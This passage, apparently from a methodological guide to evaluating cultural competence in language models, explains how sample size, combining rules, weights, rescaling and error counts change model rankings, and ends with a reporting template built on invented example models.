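| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 53 | 0.27 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

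Twenty-five models are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.1, but not 0.7 from 0.4. Desai and colleagues' results held up with about that many models because most of them are averages over many pairs of benchmarks, whereas a developer with four tests has only six pairs. About 50 models is a reasonable minimum for a small correlation table, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats more than 100 as a requirement for factor analysis.

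Models from one family also tend to behave alike, so ten versions of Qwen provide less evidence than ten independent models. Desai and colleagues studied 53 models from 31 families and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole families. A developer should also resample by family, and include as many families as possible before adding more sizes of each.

If the results show a format effect, the developer can report each format separately or use both in the score. If the tests can't distinguish two parts even after the adjustment, one score is enough for ranking models. It may not be enough for improving them, because better training usually improves both abilities, so they can rise together across models even if they are distinct. To check, the developer could train a model on formal and informal emails alone, then run both tests again. If proficiency improves and scoping doesn't, the two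 parts need separate scores.

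## Combining indicators and stating what the scores show

An evaluator with separate scores for knowledge, scoping and pragmatic proficiency can publish them side by side as a profile or combine them into a single number, called a composite. Statisticians have studied composites mostly in indexes that rank countries, and the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) collects their methods.

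A composite score is easier to read than a long list of scores, but it can hide a serious failing in one area. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 26 models handle long texts. When they extended the range from 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to a million, GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth. Its score for retrieving facts dropped from 88 to 47, while its score for learning from examples was still 98. The overall score showed that the model did worse on longer texts, but a developer would need the separate scores to know what to fix.

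Someone who has to choose one model for a product still needs an overall judgement. If they are given only a profile, they will weigh the scores privately, in a way nobody else can check. Composites can also be steadier than their components. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, 15 models summarized legal texts under three versions of the prompt. The average of three quality measures ranked the models more consistently across prompts than any single measure did, with a rank correlation of 0.683 against 0.615. However, all three measures scored the same summaries, so averaging mainly cancelled out noise and would do less for parts of a capability that really differ.

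The evaluator can publish both, as long as the composite is for a named use and the profile appears next to it.

### How the combining rule can change the ranking

Suppose Model A scores 0.90 for knowledge, 0.90 for scoping and 0.30 for pragmatic proficiency, while Model B scores 0.68 for each. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Formula for scores a, b and c | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
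| Arithmetic mean | (a + b + c) ÷ 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of a × b × c | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Model A has the higher arithmetic mean because its knowledge and scoping scores make up for its low proficiency score. The arithmetic mean is reasonable when different requests depend on different parts. If a third of users ask for facts, a third ask questions that depend on scoping and a third want help with tone, A will satisfy 70 percent of users and B 68 percent.

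If every request needs all three parts, good knowledge can't make up for a rude email. When the parts succeed or fail independently, A gets all three right in 24 percent of cases (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.30) and B in 31 percent. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this product, but a high enough score on one part can still offset a low score on another. The minimum doesn't allow this, so it suits capabilities where a serious weakness in any part should rule a model out.

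The rule also affects which improvements a developer will find worthwhile. Raising A's proficiency from 0.30 to 0.40 adds 0.03 to its arithmetic mean, and so does raising its knowledge from 0.90 to 1.00. Under the geometric mean, the first improvement adds 0.06 and the second 0.02. The harmonic mean gives weak parts even more weight. As *PRISM-VLM* (2026) notes, the effective weight of each part is proportional to one divided by its score squared, so a small gain in A's proficiency counts nine times as much as the same gain in its knowledge. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that with an arithmetic mean, a developer who wants first place should train on whichever datasets offer the largest gains, which for cultural competence might well be quizzes about food.

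Rules that penalize low scores more heavily are also more sensitive to scores that are low by chance. If B's true score is 0.68 on every part and each test has 30 items, the lowest of its three measured scores will average about 0.61. A single zero reduces the geometric mean to zero, though a model that fails all 30 items could still have a true success rate of nearly 10 percent. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) replaces zeros with one billionth to keep the calculation working. A model with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 then gets 0.0009, but with a floor of 0.01 it would get 0.20. Evaluators who use a floor should therefore publish it. The paper also usefully suggests calculating both the arithmetic and geometric means, because a large gap between them shows that the scores are uneven.

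In practice, the choice among the three means often matters little. Huang and colleagues found that no model moved more than three places when they replaced their harmonic mean with either of the others, although using the minimum moved one model seven places. Models that are good at one long-text task tend to be good at most of the others, so few have a profile as uneven as A's. Cultural tests may produce more uneven profiles, which the evaluator can check by trying several rules.

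### Parts that work in sequence

Dev and colleagues describe sensing as a gatekeeper for the later steps. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests that depend on culture. It notices this in 900, identifies the right culture in 720 of those, and gives a fluent answer in 504 of those 720.

| Step | Successes | Conditional score (share of those that passed the previous step) | Unconditional score (share of all requests) |
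|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scoping | 720 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 504 | 0.70 | 0.504 |

Overall success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Averaging the conditional scores would give 0.80, even though the model fails almost half its users. Multiplying the unconditional scores would give 0.33, because it counts early failures again at each later step. Mixing the two kinds of score also makes comparisons between models unfair. Another model with a conditional fluency score of 0.60 might look better than this one, whose unconditional score is 0.504. It is actually worse at that step, since this model's conditional score is 0.70.

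A third kind of fluency score comes from naming the culture in every request, so that the model doesn't need sensing or scoping. This tests fluency on all 1,000 requests, including the 280 that the model would otherwise have got wrong at an earlier step. Those 280 requests may be harder. If the score is 0.62, multiplying it by 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.45, which is not the model's real success rate. It's safest to measure overall success directly, on complete answers to ordinary requests, and use the scores for the separate steps to explain it.

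The conditional scores are useful for deciding what to improve. If the other rates stayed the same, perfect sensing would raise overall success to 0.56, perfect scoping to 0.63 and perfect fluency to 0.72. These figures don't cover the opposite mistake, such as bringing culture into a question about the area of a circle, so that mistake needs its own error rate.

### Choosing the weights

Weights can reverse a ranking even if the rule stays the same. A travel assistant mostly needs facts and scoping, so its developer might give knowledge 50 percent of the weight, scoping 40 and proficiency 10. For an assistant that drafts messages in an office, 20, 20 and 60 might be better. Model B scores 0.68 whatever the weights, because its three scores are equal. Model A's score varies widely:

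| Weights for knowledge, scoping and proficiency | A's arithmetic mean | A's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Travel: 50, 40, 10 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Office: 20, 20, 60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

A scores higher under both means when the weights are set for travel, and B does when they are set for office messages. The two means disagree only when the weights are equal, and equal weights don't reflect any particular use. Choosing the use first may therefore be enough to determine the ranking.

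OECD points out that the weights in a weighted average are rates of exchange between indicators, rather than the measures of importance people usually take them for. With the travel weights, a one-point gain in knowledge offsets a five-point loss in proficiency. An evaluator who finds that exchange absurd should change the weights or the rule for combining scores.

Equal weighting still requires the evaluator to choose whether to weight indicators or capabilities equally. Eight of Dev and colleagues' eleven indicators belong to fluency and one belongs to sensing, so weighting the indicators equally gives fluency 73 percent of the total and sensing 9 percent. Weighting the three capabilities equally gives each 33 percent.

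Experts can set the weights by dividing 100 points among the indicators. The OECD suggests this method for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people become inconsistent with more. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think most urgently needs fixing, which isn't the same as what matters most to users. Another method is for experts to compare indicators two at a time.

Statistical methods derive weights from the data, but they can give little weight to an indicator that varies separately from the rest, which makes them a poor choice for a formative set. The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that maximize its score. In OECD's example, Finland, the United States and Sweden all received perfect scores. A developer could use the same method to make almost any model look good at something, and two models scored with different weights aren't comparable.

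Before applying any weights, the evaluator has to put the scores on a common scale. One common method sets the lowest score in the sample to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose knowledge scores range from 0.85 to 0.95 and proficiency scores from 0.20 to 0.80. Model C scores 0.95 for knowledge and 0.50 for proficiency, and Model D scores 0.85 and 0.80. D has the higher average, by 0.83 to 0.73. After rescaling, C leads by 0.75 to 0.50, because a difference of 0.10 in knowledge now counts as much as a difference of 0.60 in proficiency. Scaling against a fixed reference, such as the average score of local people, keeps the result from depending on which models are in the sample.

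### Checking how much the choices matter

The OECD's main example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure with eight indicators, such as patents and years of schooling. With equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth of 23 countries under the arithmetic mean and 16th under the geometric mean. It ranked ninth under a third rule, which compares countries in pairs and counts the indicators on which each does better. It ranked second under the arithmetic mean when the weights came from experts' paired comparisons.

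The handbook then recalculated the index many times, randomly varying the scaling method, the combining rule, the weighting method, the expert who supplied the weights and which indicator, if any, to leave out. Countries moved an average of almost three places from their official ranks. On its own, the combining rule explained about 25 percent of the variation in the size of this shift. Leaving out an indicator explained 15 percent, the weighting method 4 percent and scaling almost nothing. About half the variation came from combinations of choices, so changing one choice at a time would have missed much of the instability. Using the arithmetic mean throughout made the ranking much more stable.

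An evaluator of language models can run the same check in a spreadsheet. The check should include only choices that a reasonable person might make for the intended use. For example, it should leave out the minimum if everyone agrees that the parts can compensate for one another. The evaluator can then calculate the share of plausible combinations in which A beats B. If that share is close to half, the evaluator should report that the ranking depends on the choices.

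With 30 items per part, A's two-point lead under the equally weighted arithmetic mean has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the scores don't establish a lead that another rule could reverse.

### Counting errors and wins

Dev and colleagues argue that no single number captures cultural intelligence and that evaluators should combine results differently for different goals. They suggest three measures that avoid averaging unlike scores.

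One summary score is the expected number of errors in a given number of queries. Fifty errors per 1,000 is easy to understand, but the score counts every error equally, whether the model gets a dish's ingredients wrong or insults a grieving family. It can also hide differences between groups. If 900 of the queries come from a majority group and 100 from a minority, a model could make 18 errors for the majority and 32 for the minority, which are error rates of 2 and 32 percent.

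"Distance to first error" is the number of queries a model answers before it makes a mistake. If errors are independent and happen 5 percent of the time, the first will come at the 20th query on average, and a ten-question conversation will have a 40 percent chance of containing at least one. This measure is closer to what a user experiences. But a single run is not very informative, because the first error could easily be at the second query or the 50th. The measure also depends on the order of the questions, and because it leaves out everything after the first mistake, it can't distinguish a model that recovers from one that keeps failing.

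Dev and colleagues recommend choosing between two models by counting how often each gives the better answer to the same query. This count doesn't show how much better the answers are, or whether either model is good. A model could win 60 percent of queries by a slightly better phrase and cause serious offence in the other 40 percent. With three models, the results may not produce a ranking. Suppose one query ranks them A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three queries, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in elections.

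### Matching claims to evidence

A score supports a claim only if the test produced the kind of evidence the claim requires. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* gives a rough guide for its three levels, and this table extends that guide to the decision to release a model.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows facts about Japanese customs | Questions on many topics and regions, with answers that local people have checked, and an audit for stereotypes | A high score on one topic, or on a general knowledge test |
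| It responds suitably in one exchange | Ordinary requests, with people who know the culture judging the tone and framing of each answer | Correct answers to questions about etiquette |
| It is ready for use in Japan | Conversations in which users reveal new circumstances, trials with real users, and error rates for each group and type of harm | Either of the first two claims |

The most common mistake is to treat evidence for a narrow claim as evidence for a broader one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported claim about a capability doesn't show what will happen in practice, and that each step in the inference needs its own justification. In the Igbo study, for example, models that recognized the right answers often couldn't explain them.

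To test the third claim, an evaluator can introduce an important detail, such as the user's religion, after the model's first answer. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest scoring whether the model refers to the new detail, corrects its earlier assumptions without further prompting and remains respectful. Trials with real users should follow, because a simulated user may reveal such details more clearly than a person would. These trials are still unusual. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83 percent of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30 percent included human-centred evaluation and 15 percent combined the two.

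Ideally, an evaluator would also compare the scores with a trusted standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) left out this kind of validity because no such standard exists for the capabilities it examined. It also left out the consequences of using the scores, since its subject was whether claims were true. Cultural competence has no accepted standard either, but an evaluator who declares a model ready can't leave out the consequences, because calling it ready is advice to use it. How much evidence is enough therefore depends partly on the stakes. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), the same result can mean different things in healthcare and in entertainment. An error rate that is tolerable for film recommendations may be far too high for a hospital.

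### Misplaced trust and dominant norms

Dev and colleagues worry that users will take a high score as proof that a system is safe and suitable for them. They don't test this, but it is plausible, particularly for people asking about a culture they don't know. A traveller who can't tell good advice about a Japanese funeral from bad has little besides the score to judge the system by. Users are also likely to trust a label such as "cultural intelligence: 92 percent" more than "correct on 92 percent of questions about Japanese food and holidays", though both could describe the same result.

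A model can also score highly by encouraging conformity. Suppose a woman is expected by local custom to cook for every gathering of her husband's family, and she asks how to get out of it. A model that explains the custom and advises her to comply could get full marks for norm adherence without helping her. Dev and colleagues suggest writing down the norms behind each score, so that developers can choose which to follow and override harmful ones. This makes the choice visible, but it also lets a distant company decide which of a community's customs are harmful. Publishing the norms and the names or backgrounds of the people who approved them at least allows the community to object. The evaluator can also report separately how well the model serves people who keep a custom and people who don't, as Varadarajan and colleagues did with health advice.

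### A reporting template

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations on evaluation practice from 52 studies and found agreement that reporting is a weak point. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark documents often leave the construct undefined and give little item-level evidence for how to interpret the scores. The one-page template below is meant to address both problems. Its entries are invented, with Models A and B as candidates for drafting office messages.

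| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In single requests for Japanese workplace messages, Model B adopts a suitable tone more often than Model A |
| Not claimed | Readiness for unsupervised use, or adaptation over several turns |
| Parts | Knowledge of office customs; scoping; pragmatic proficiency, here meaning content and register |
| Test | 200 items per part, written in 2026; culture named except in scoping items; no web search; exact prompts and model versions attached |
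| Scoring | Answer keys for knowledge and scoping; three Japanese office workers judge each message |
| Profile | A: 0.90, 0.90, 0.30. B: 0.68, 0.68, 0.68. Margins of error: 4 to 6 points |
| Composite | Weighted geometric mean, because each message needs all three parts. Weights of 20, 20 and 60, fixed before testing. A: 0.47. B: 0.68 |
| Other choices | B also leads under the arithmetic mean with these weights. With equal weights, A leads by two points under the arithmetic mean |
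| Failures | Refusals, counted as errors: A 1 percent, B 3 percent. The five most harmful answers from each model attached |
| Norms and people | Customs of large Tokyo firms; raters from 12 companies; smaller firms and other regions untested |
| Item data | Half the items published in full; scores released for all of them |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when either developer updates its model |

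If an announcement has room for only one line of this table, it should use the claim, which, unlike the composite score, specifies the task, the language and the comparison.
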